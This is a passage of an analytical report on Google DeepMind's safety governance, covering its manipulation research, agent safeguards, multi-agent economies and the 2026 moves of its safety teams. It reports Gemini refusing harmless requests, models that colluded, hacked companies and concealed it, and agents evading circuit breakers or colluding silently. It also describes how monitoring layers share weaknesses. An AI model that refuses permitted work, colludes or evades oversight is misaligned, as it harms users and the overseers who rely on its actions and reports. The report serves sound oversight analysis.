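Akbulut and colleagues list further limits. They couldn't ethically cause real harm, so they measured small decisions with little money at stake. They studied only text conversations with individuals, and didn't test AI companions, highly personalised manipulation or the use of AI to write propaganda. They also asked for people's final views soon after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes last.

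### The critical capability level

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation as a domain in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the domain's critical capability level if somebody could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

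The level is narrower than the everyday meaning of manipulation. Google explains in its *Progress Report* that the level covers harm on a severe scale from a model's direct interactions with people. A chatbot that pushes one customer into a bad purchase wouldn't reach it. Neither would a model that only writes propaganda for people to distribute, although such a model could do great damage. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially". Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory" when it announced the manipulation study in March.

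Google classes manipulation as a form of misuse. That fits the AI told to manipulate, since someone deliberately gave it harmful instructions, but it is a poorer fit for the AI told to persuade. A supplement company might ask a chatbot to sell its product honestly, and the chatbot might frighten customers without being told to. By the definitions in the 2025 paper, this could be misalignment, because neither the developer nor the company wanted it. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that many small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which is close to what the 2025 paper calls a structural risk.

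### A threshold or continuous study

The best reason to treat manipulation as a severe risk is that small effects add up when a model talks to millions of people. In the policy experiments, about 14 more people in every hundred changed sides after talking to the AI told to persuade them than after reading the cards. If this effect held outside the laboratory and lasted, a campaign that reached a million opponents of a policy would persuade about 140,000 more of them with the AI than with the cards. Both conditions are uncertain, but the possibility is serious enough to examine before a model is released.

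A critical level also requires the company to act, whereas a research team can publish worrying findings without influencing a launch. Without that requirement, managers could easily postpone action until the evidence is stronger, and because manipulation varies so much, the evidence might never be strong enough.

However, the study's results make a threshold hard to set. Gemini's influence depended on the subject, the country and what the researchers compared it with. A model could be below any reasonable threshold on health and above it on investment. Google also couldn't rely on counting manipulative tactics, because they didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds. If facts are what persuade people, a campaign that used only carefully selected true statements might change many beliefs without any of the eight tactics.

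A threshold may also miss gradual change. Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is reassuring about that one model. But if each new model were only slightly more effective than the last, the gains might add up to a large increase over several generations without any single comparison showing a significant one. To detect this, Google would also have to compare new models with a fixed baseline.

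People who study users continuously are better able to notice slow changes and harms that aren't severe. They can investigate the use of chatbots for companionship or mental health as it begins, and check whether effects from an experiment also occur in real products. Weidinger and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how bad a result must be to delay a launch.

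Owen Larter, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, says in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem* that there is "a little bit of a danger in segmenting different risks". He thinks the same steps apply to everything from child safety to biological weapons: understanding the technology, studying its effects in use, and testing the remedies. This is reasonable advice about research, but the company still has to decide which results can stop a release.

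Google DeepMind probably needs both a threshold for manipulation and continuous research, so that findings can lead to action and the threshold can be corrected if it is in the wrong place. But the research can lag behind model releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the full manipulation study four months later. It can't easily recruit thousands of people in three countries for every new version, so its staff will often have to rely on simulated conversations. In the study's simulations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often as it did with real people.

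## Who works on mistakes and structural risks

In their 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues left mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, and they left structural risks largely to new norms and institutions. At Google, product teams and testers handle most mistakes. A few DeepMind researchers study structural risks, mainly by proposing rules for markets where AI agents trade with each other.

### The pause of Gemini's image generator

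In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard, that could create pictures of people. MobileSyrup reported that the app drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and that it added people who weren't white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 22 February, Google stopped the app from creating any images of people.

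Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), giving two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It wanted a range because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for footballers may not want them all to look alike. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

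Both faults were side effects of measures against other problems, so tests for those original problems could easily have missed them. A tester can check whether the range of people is wide enough by asking for a hundred pictures of doctors, but would find the error with the soldiers only by asking for a subject that calls for a narrow range.

This failure may not be a mistake under the 2025 paper's definitions, although most people would call it one. Shah and colleagues say that a system knows why its output is harmful if the reason lies in the system or its training, and Raghavan traced the fault to tuning. Gemini could almost certainly have described the Founding Fathers correctly in words. That would make the case misalignment, because Google had trained the system to do something Google didn't want. However, the app relied on a separate image model, Imagen 2, which may have contained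 much less historical knowledge. The label makes little practical difference here, since the remedy is better tuning and wider testing either way, and the harm was far too small for the paper's plan to cover. But a company can't easily assign all mistakes to one team if it has to investigate each failure to find out whether it is a mistake.

The public explanation came from Raghavan, a product executive whose responsibilities included Search and advertising (Gizmodo, 2024). He stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and from Google's underlying AI models, but didn't say whether any safety team had reviewed the feature. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, though he didn't promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive.

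### Factual errors and accidents by agents

Raghavan also reminded users that all large language models sometimes get things wrong, and recommended Google Search for current events. Google has since published more systematic tests of accuracy. Its *Progress Report* describes the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests from November 2025 with four kinds of questions: those about images, those about long documents, those that require a search, and those a model must answer from memory.

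The distinction is useful because the errors have different remedies. If a model answering from memory gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening, access to a search engine may help. If it gives the wrong year when summarising a document that contains the correct one, another search probably won't. Google doesn't name the team behind the tests in its *Progress Report* or give a score that a model must reach before release.

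Errors matter more when a model can act, as Gemini can in the Chrome browser, where it carries out tasks on websites for users. As a safeguard, Google has added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews the agent's proposed actions and vetoes those that don't match what the user wanted. Google also limits the agent to websites and data related to its task, and requires the user to confirm sensitive actions, including payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

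If someone asks the agent to buy a train ticket for this Friday and it chooses next Friday, the critic might notice the wrong date. If it doesn't, the user can still catch the error before paying. But cancelling the wrong restaurant booking might not count as a sensitive action, and then the user would depend on the critic to catch the mistake.

These safeguards partly support the 2025 paper's argument that defences against adversaries also prevent accidents. The critic can veto a wrong purchase whether the agent misread the request, pursued its own aim or followed instructions a scammer had hidden on a web page. But Chrome also has a classifier that checks only for hidden instructions, which would not catch a misread date.

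Google's Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of AI, including advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Google doesn't say where in the company the team sits. Google has also built an imitation of the web where agents can fail without damaging real sites, and is introducing "Buddy Agents", which record what other agents do and check whether they follow the rules. At DeepMind, Gemini Safety has been recruiting people to train agents to act safely over long tasks, so it probably deals with many of the same accidents.

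Robots can cause physical accidents. In March 2025 Google published a method for writing "constitutions", sets of rules that guide a robot's actions. Google and Princeton University also showed how to predict some robot failures without testing the physical robot.

### How acceptable agents can cause harm together

Checking each AI agent separately can miss dangers that come from how agents interact. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a future in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another faster than people can follow. Its main precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden market collapse.

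As a simplified example, suppose a hundred agents hold the same asset for cautious owners. Ten will sell once the price has fallen by 1 per cent, another ten at 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent. Each sale lowers the price by 0.15 per cent of its starting value. If bad news causes a fall of 1 per cent, the first ten agents sell and increase the fall to 2.5 per cent. That makes the next ten sell, and the fall continues until all hundred have sold and the price is down 16 per cent.

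Each owner had a sensible rule for limiting losses. Retraining one agent to keep its asset would still leave a fall of 15.85 per cent, so this is a structural risk by the 2025 paper's definition. A "circuit breaker" that halted all trading at 5 per cent would prevent most of the fall.

How much this matters to people depends on permeability, which Tomašev and colleagues define as the extent to which events in the agents' economy affect the human one and vice versa. A crash in a sealed test market harms nobody outside it, but a completely sealed market is useless. The researchers suggest partly separating the two economies by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. No single company can decide how permeable the whole economy becomes. Unless something changes, the researchers expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between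 it and the human one.

Harm can also build up without a crash. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If assistants negotiate constantly, people who can afford the best ones may gain a small advantage in each of thousands of deals. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power, an idea based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on justice. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. The researchers admit that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say.

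### General intelligence spread across a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues extend the argument to AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone, and call this "patchwork AGI". In their small-scale example, an agent producing a financial report uses a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results.

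The economic reason for expecting this is that businesses often choose a cheap specialist model over an expensive general one. Tomašev and colleagues also argued that individual models were still unreliable, with most managing only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That reason has weakened, because by May 2026 METR, which measures these time spans, estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Stronger single models make it more likely that AGI will first appear in one system, though specialists may still be cheaper for most work.

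If patchwork AGI emerged, nobody might notice at first, because Google's Frontier Safety Framework tests individual models, and every model in a network could remain below every threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring which tasks groups of agents can complete together and looking for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. The possibility of patchwork AGI challenges an assumption in the 2025 paper that dangerous abilities will appear first in large models from a few central developers.

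### The proposed markets and limits

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The table lists some of the measures.

| Danger | Proposed measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast chain reactions | Circuit breakers that slow or halt activity | Agents may learn to stay just below a known trigger |
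| Near-identical entries that clog a shared database | A fee that rises with an entry's similarity to existing ones | Duplicates are sometimes useful |
| Malicious or careless agents | An identity tied to a legal owner, and a deposit that the agent can lose | Someone has to judge who was at fault |
| Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating | Searches for suspicious patterns in transactions, with penalties | There are no messages to find |
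| A group of agents that gains too much power | Taxes on excessive computing power, and extra inspections | The authority in charge could itself be captured |

Safety also costs money. Suppose a thoroughly checked agent charges 12 cents for a task and an unchecked one charges 10 cents, but the unchecked agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 of damage. That risk adds an expected 5 cents, so the unchecked agent costs society 15 cents per task and the checked one is the better choice. But if other people bear the damage, the customer saves 2 cents by choosing the unchecked agent, and careful developers lose business.

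A 5-cent tax or insurance premium on the unchecked agent would reverse the choice. Tomašev and colleagues also propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. All these measures require someone to estimate the risk, which the researchers concede isn't always possible in advance for complex tasks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, discusses the patchwork hypothesis and lists this cost problem among the gaps in its framework.

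The four layers offer strong protection only if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer independently misses one dangerous event in ten, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if 2 per cent of dangerous events exploit a weakness that all four share, the layers together miss at least 2 per cent, or 200 times as many. Shared weaknesses are quite likely if many agents, and the AI systems that oversee them, are copies of the same model. The researchers mention copies mainly as an advantage, because copies should cooperate more easily.

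For fast-moving markets, *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends three levels of oversight. AI overseers would watch transactions and flag problems, a second automated system could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest or most serious cases. This would make good use of the experts' limited time, but they would see only what the automated systems passed on.

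### Whether such a market could work

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators could observe and restrict transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is hard to inspect. This argument is strong if agents have to use the regulated market, but much weaker if an agent economy grows by accident on the open web, which the same researchers expect by default.

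Safety also conflicts with usefulness. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends separating the market from the internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having people approve actions that affect the outside world. But every useful connection is also a possible escape route, and agents could produce more requests than people can check.

The two papers are in tension over technical standards. In September 2025 the researchers called for open standards that would let any agent find, negotiate with and pay any other. In December they warned that if connecting agents became almost effortless, the agent economy could grow faster than its safeguards. One existing standard is Google's own Agent2Agent protocol, so the question is one for Google as well as governments. The positions are compatible if standards include safety requirements from the start, but companies have an obvious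 incentive to make connecting agents easy first.

Neither paper tests its proposals experimentally, and *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its measures as undeveloped. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised trials with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. It also proposes that lawmakers treat a coordinated group of agents as a single legally liable entity, much like a company. It recommends training and a stronger social safety net for people who lose work to agents.

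### The authors and the research on society after AGI

Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Julian Jacobs and Simon Osindero worked on both *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*. Joel Leibo, William Cunningham and Iason Gabriel joined them for the first paper, and Sébastien Krier for the second. Gabriel's earlier work dealt with human values in AI and the ethics of AI assistants. All eight are listed under Google DeepMind, and Cunningham is also listed under the University of Toronto, but neither paper names a team. Shah and colleagues did not include any of them when they named ASAT's leaders in August 2024.

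DeepMind had studied such questions before. An undated company hiring notice describes a Long-term Strategy and Governance Team that mapped AI's risks and opportunities and recommended norms and institutions for governing it. This was quite possibly Allan Dafoe's AI governance team (Dafoe was an ASAT leader in 2024), but the notice isn't enough to confirm that.

Several job advertisements deal with what happens after AGI:

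- Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, which the company withdrew in April 2025, covered the path to superintelligence, machine consciousness and the effects of AGI on the foundations of society. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* quoted duties that also included research on economics, law and education.
- An undated advertisement from Google DeepMind was for a scientist to study AGI's political, economic, social and cultural effects.
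- Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026), dated 7 March, describes a team "uniquely mandated to map the post-AGI future". This job is about technical progress, including forecasts and how the abilities of "group agents" grow with scale.
- DeepMind also advertised a social science position in Post-AGI Research, again on the effects on society.

By March 2026, Google DeepMind had a team to study technical and social questions about the period after AGI. The team's interest in group agents is close to Tomašev and colleagues' work, but this doesn't show that they are on the team. The job advertisements describe what the company wanted to study, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done the research.

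### Who can act on the findings

The people who can act on mistakes are fairly easy to identify. Google puts applications through expert risk reviews and several specialised forums before launch, while DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models. A reviewer who found that an image generator misrepresented history could ask for more safeguards before release. Google can also withdraw a feature quickly after the public finds a fault, as it did in 2024.

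Of the bodies in Google's published account, the AGI Futures Council comes closest to working on structural risks. Its subjects include how to distribute AGI's benefits widely and how to agree on national and international standards, but it only makes recommendations. The company also presents the two papers on agent economies as research and doesn't commit to their proposals.

Google's published policies set few firm requirements for mistakes or structural risks. Its content policies cover areas such as medical information, and Chrome's agent must ask before it spends money, but these rules don't set an acceptable error rate. None of the four domains in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework is devoted to either kind of risk.

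Extending that framework to mistakes would be difficult, because its thresholds are based on what a model can do. Many mistakes happen because a model isn't capable enough, so a weak model can be below every critical level and still be dangerous in the wrong job. A limit on errors would have to depend on the job and be much lower for an agent that manages a power grid than for one that suggests recipes.

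A threshold for structural risk would have to be based on something outside the model, such as how much trade passes between agents or how many of them share the same weaknesses. No company can see the whole market, but Google could require the agents on its own services to have identifiable owners, and suspend those agents when their combined activity becomes unstable.

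## The 2026 move of the responsibility team to Google's Global Affairs division

Google DeepMind got a new leader in August 2026. Later that month, its responsibility team of about 90 people under Helen King learned that it would move to Global Affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. The teams that work on misalignment and on Gemini's safety training appear to have stayed in DeepMind.

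### The change of leadership

On 5 August Google published messages to staff from Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice-president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Google abolished Google DeepMind's separate title of chief executive, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

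Jeff Dean left on the same day, after 27 years at Google, to start a company that will try to automate scientific research. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that his co-founders include Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead the Gemini team. Another Gemini leader, Noam Shazeer, had left for OpenAI in June. A Google spokesperson said that Dean's departure was unrelated to Hassabis's new job.

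Google was struggling at the time to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A day later, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement that lets the American military use Google's technology.

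Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps towards AGI right, and that he wanted time to influence them. Neither mentioned the safety or responsibility teams, just as neither had in April 2023. Kavukcuoglu is now responsible both for releasing Gemini on time and for researchers whose findings might delay it. Hassabis had the same conflict of interest for the previous three years.

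### The plan to move the responsibility team

*The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the transfer, in the last week of August. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, credits the reporter Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing it. The newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an article by Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers.

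The team was to move in early September. DIGITIMES describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation, and Blueprint for Free Speech writes that Google wanted to integrate DeepMind more closely with the rest of the company. These accounts all predate the move. No public source confirms the date it took effect or reports how many of the 90 people moved.

### What the staff feared

Team members told their managers that the move would make their research less independent. Their worry is understandable, because Global Affairs represents Google to lawmakers and regulators. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini made lonely users lonelier while colleagues in the division were arguing against a law on chatbots, their new managers would have a reason to delay the study or soften its wording, even if nobody asked them to.

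The staff also feared losing touch with the people who build Gemini. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that they thought this could stop them from asking the right research questions. For example, a researcher who doesn't know that a chatbot will soon have a feature for remembering months of conversation won't think to study, before its release, whether users become more attached to the chatbot.

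Some members were alarmed enough to ask for a transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. This probably helped King keep the team together. It also left anyone who objected strongly with little choice but to accept the move or leave the company, so a stable headcount afterwards wouldn't be evidence that staff had changed their minds.

### How King and Google replied

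King assured staff that the team would keep its focus, headcount, computing resources and ability to publish, the Russian technology site iXBT reported on 30 August. Google told *The Wall Street Journal* that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. By bringing the responsibility teams closer together, it said, "we're strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

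There is a better case for the move than Google gave in its short statement. Most of the old Responsible Innovation team moved to Trust and Safety in 2024, when Trust and Safety was part of Global Affairs and was expanding its own AI testing. If Trust and Safety is still there, the transfer puts two groups that test the same models into one division. They could share outside experts and secret test prompts, and they might find tests that both had been running.

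The transfer also means the team no longer reports to the executive responsible for releasing Gemini. A tester whose promotion depends on the head of a delayed product may find it hard to recommend a further delay. For much the same reason, many companies have their internal auditors report to someone outside the business they audit.

But Global Affairs isn't neutral either. DeepMind's managers have an incentive to dispute bad results before a launch, while policy staff have an incentive to keep them from governments and the press. Policy staff will also have to defend the product if it causes a scandal, so they have some reason to want problems found early. It isn't obvious which incentives are worse for a testing team, and the answer may differ between a secret test related to weapons and a study meant for publication.

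The staff have the better argument about access to the developers, and much of it comes from Google's own reasoning. In 2024 Pichai moved other responsibility researchers into DeepMind so that they would be near the people building the models. Google did not explain in its statement why this matters less two years later. One possible explanation is that testing has become more routine. The Frontier Safety Framework now sets out when a model needs a full assessment, so testers depend less on friendly developers to tell them. That works reasonably well for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but does little for research on effects that no rule covers yet.

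King's assurances have some value, particularly the one on publication, because outsiders can partly check it by watching what the team publishes. Headcount and computing resources are harder to observe, and a later budget could reduce either. The team could also keep all its staff and computing resources but still learn about new Gemini features too late.

### What a reporting line can and cannot change

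Moving a team to another division can change who interprets a model's score on a biology exam, though not the score itself. The conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN risks depended partly on estimates of harm that Google DeepMind called highly uncertain, and a manager can influence such estimates without changing the data. Managers also decide whom to hire, which studies to fund, and which results to take to senior staff.

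Timing also matters. Suppose developers finish a model eight weeks before its planned release. Testing takes three weeks, and correcting a fault and retesting takes another four, which leaves a week to spare. If the testers receive the model two weeks later, the same work ends a week after the planned release. The testers then have to ask for a delay, which executives are much more likely to dispute than a routine correction.

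There is no public evidence that the team ever had formal power to stop a release, so it is not known to have lost any in the move. Google's launch reviews and the Frontier Safety Framework apply to its models whichever division employs the testers, so the company still has to assess CBRN risks.

King's position may therefore matter more than the name of her division. If she is still co-chair of DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, as she was in March 2026, the team still has a good way to reach the developers. If she had to give up that seat, the team would lose much more than it would from the change of division alone. Google hasn't said whether she kept it.

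The early evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few weeks after the planned date of the transfer, and published a far longer safety report than it had for Gemini 3 Pro. Testing didn't collapse, but much of the work on Argon must have begun before September, and a long report doesn't show how easily the testers could reach the developers. Releases in 2027 will provide better evidence.

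Outside testing could reduce the importance of Google's internal arrangements. Before he gave up his old job, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. It would test the strongest models before and after release. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that the proposal had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. Google's own testers have a similar problem, because they can report a danger but somebody else decides how to respond.

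### The safety teams that stayed in DeepMind

The accounts of the transfer mention, but do not name, research teams that would remain in DeepMind. Other sources make it fairly clear that these included ASAT and Gemini Safety, though most of this evidence is from before September.

| Group | Division | Leader | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind as a whole | Reports to Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, with Hassabis as chair | Messages to staff, August 2026 |
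| AI Safety and Alignment organisation | Google DeepMind | Probably still Anca Dragan | An undated profile |
| ASAT | Google DeepMind | Rohin Shah | The team's posts, July 2026 |
| Gemini Safety | Google DeepMind | Not public | Job advertisement, June 2026 |
| Responsibility team | Global Affairs, from September 2026 as planned | Helen King | Press reports, August 2026 |

On 5 June 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a senior scientist to join Gemini Safety and work closely with the AGI safety team and the people who carry out Gemini's later training. If Gemini Safety or the AGI safety team had moved to Global Affairs, they would have had to do this work across two divisions, and none of the reports on the transfer mentions such a change.

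In an undated job advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, Google DeepMind places the role in a team called Post-Training & Alignment. The manager would coordinate "all safety initiatives", from test infrastructure to ASAT's research. So the people who plan and schedule safety research seem to work alongside those who plan Gemini's training. This fits ASAT's recent interest in current models, but it doesn't show that the researchers themselves report to the head of Gemini's training.

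Shah is the only leader of ASAT named in its July 2026 posts, and Wiblin also introduces him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment. In August 2024 he shared the job with Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Observer wrote in September 2026 that Shane Legg "leads Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety teams", a stronger role than executive sponsor, his title in 2024. Legg may have taken on more direct responsibility, but the article is imprecise about titles. It calls Hassabis "CEO and Chair" shortly after explaining that the post of chief executive no longer exists. The descriptions of Shah and Legg are compatible if Shah runs the team and Legg is the senior executive above him.

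Dragan's position is less certain. An undated speaker profile from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, lists her as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. She presented Google's safety work on Argon to the public that autumn. Google hasn't announced a successor, so she most likely still leads the umbrella organisation. The ASAT posts may leave her out only because she no longer helps to run that team.

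Even less is publicly known about Dafoe. Neither Google nor the team has said when or why he stopped being named among ASAT's leaders, or what he does now. This does not mean he has left the company.

### Resignations from the AGI safety team

Two of ASAT's researchers announced in September that they had resigned. Josh Engels had worked on the tests of sparse autoencoders and on the Gemini probes. He wrote on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier, around 22 August, a few days before the press reported the responsibility team's transfer. He joined METR.

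In *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'*, Raj reports why Engels left. AI companies hope to reach superintelligence by having AI systems build better AI systems, and Engels thinks nobody yet knows how to make the systems safe enough to start that process. He cited recent cases in which models had colluded, hacked companies and hidden what they had done. He thought these incidents were not very dangerous in themselves but showed that current models were not aligned well enough, and that models seemed to be getting less aligned over time. At METR he planned to study how training causes misalignment and whether existing safeguards are sufficient.

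Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation two days later. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to slow down, coordinate their work and be more open about it. He planned to help more people work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

Neither man has publicly blamed the transfer, and Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. They objected to the speed of the whole industry. Two people are also a small share of the team. Still, losing Engels hurts the interpretability work, and he is noticeably more pessimistic about the danger than Shah.

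### Who decides how customers may use the models

The dispute over military contracts shows how little influence a safety researcher may have, even inside DeepMind. Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop the agreement with the Pentagon. In an article recounting Turner's story, Zvi writes that the agreement lets the military use Google's models for essentially anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. He adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that something like this would not happen.

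This is one former employee's experience, retold by a critic of the deal, and it doesn't identify the executives who approved the contract. But it suggests they could go ahead despite objections from within the laboratory. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles. The Responsibility and Safety Council also applies those principles, but Google hasn't said whether the council considered this agreement.

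Two more researchers, senior research scientist Andreas Kirsch and London-based research engineer Sofia Liguori, left over military work in October. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. The responsibility team's tests largely did not cover such concerns. A model can pass every test for misuse, and the developer can still sell it for purposes that some of its staff consider harmful.

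### What employees may say in public

Liguori and Kirsch also drew attention to a clause in their agreements with Google. As IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Kirsch published the wording from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024 and pointed out that it made no exception for whistleblowing. Some current employees in Britain then found the same clause in their own contracts.

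*The Washington Post* reported on 3 November that dozens of staff had discussed it on an internal messaging platform. Many had signed the clause as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). An employee told the *Post* that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

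On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifetime part from new employees' contracts. A spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Existing contracts remain unchanged. The employees want Google to change those too, because a promise not to enforce the clause gives them less legal certainty than removing it would.

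British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a "protected disclosure". For a disclosure to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, another breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or a similar failure. Evidence that Google had released a model despite a failed weapons test might well meet that standard. A complaint that the responsibility team now hears about new models two weeks late probably wouldn't, although outsiders would need that sort of information to judge whether the transfer had done any harm.
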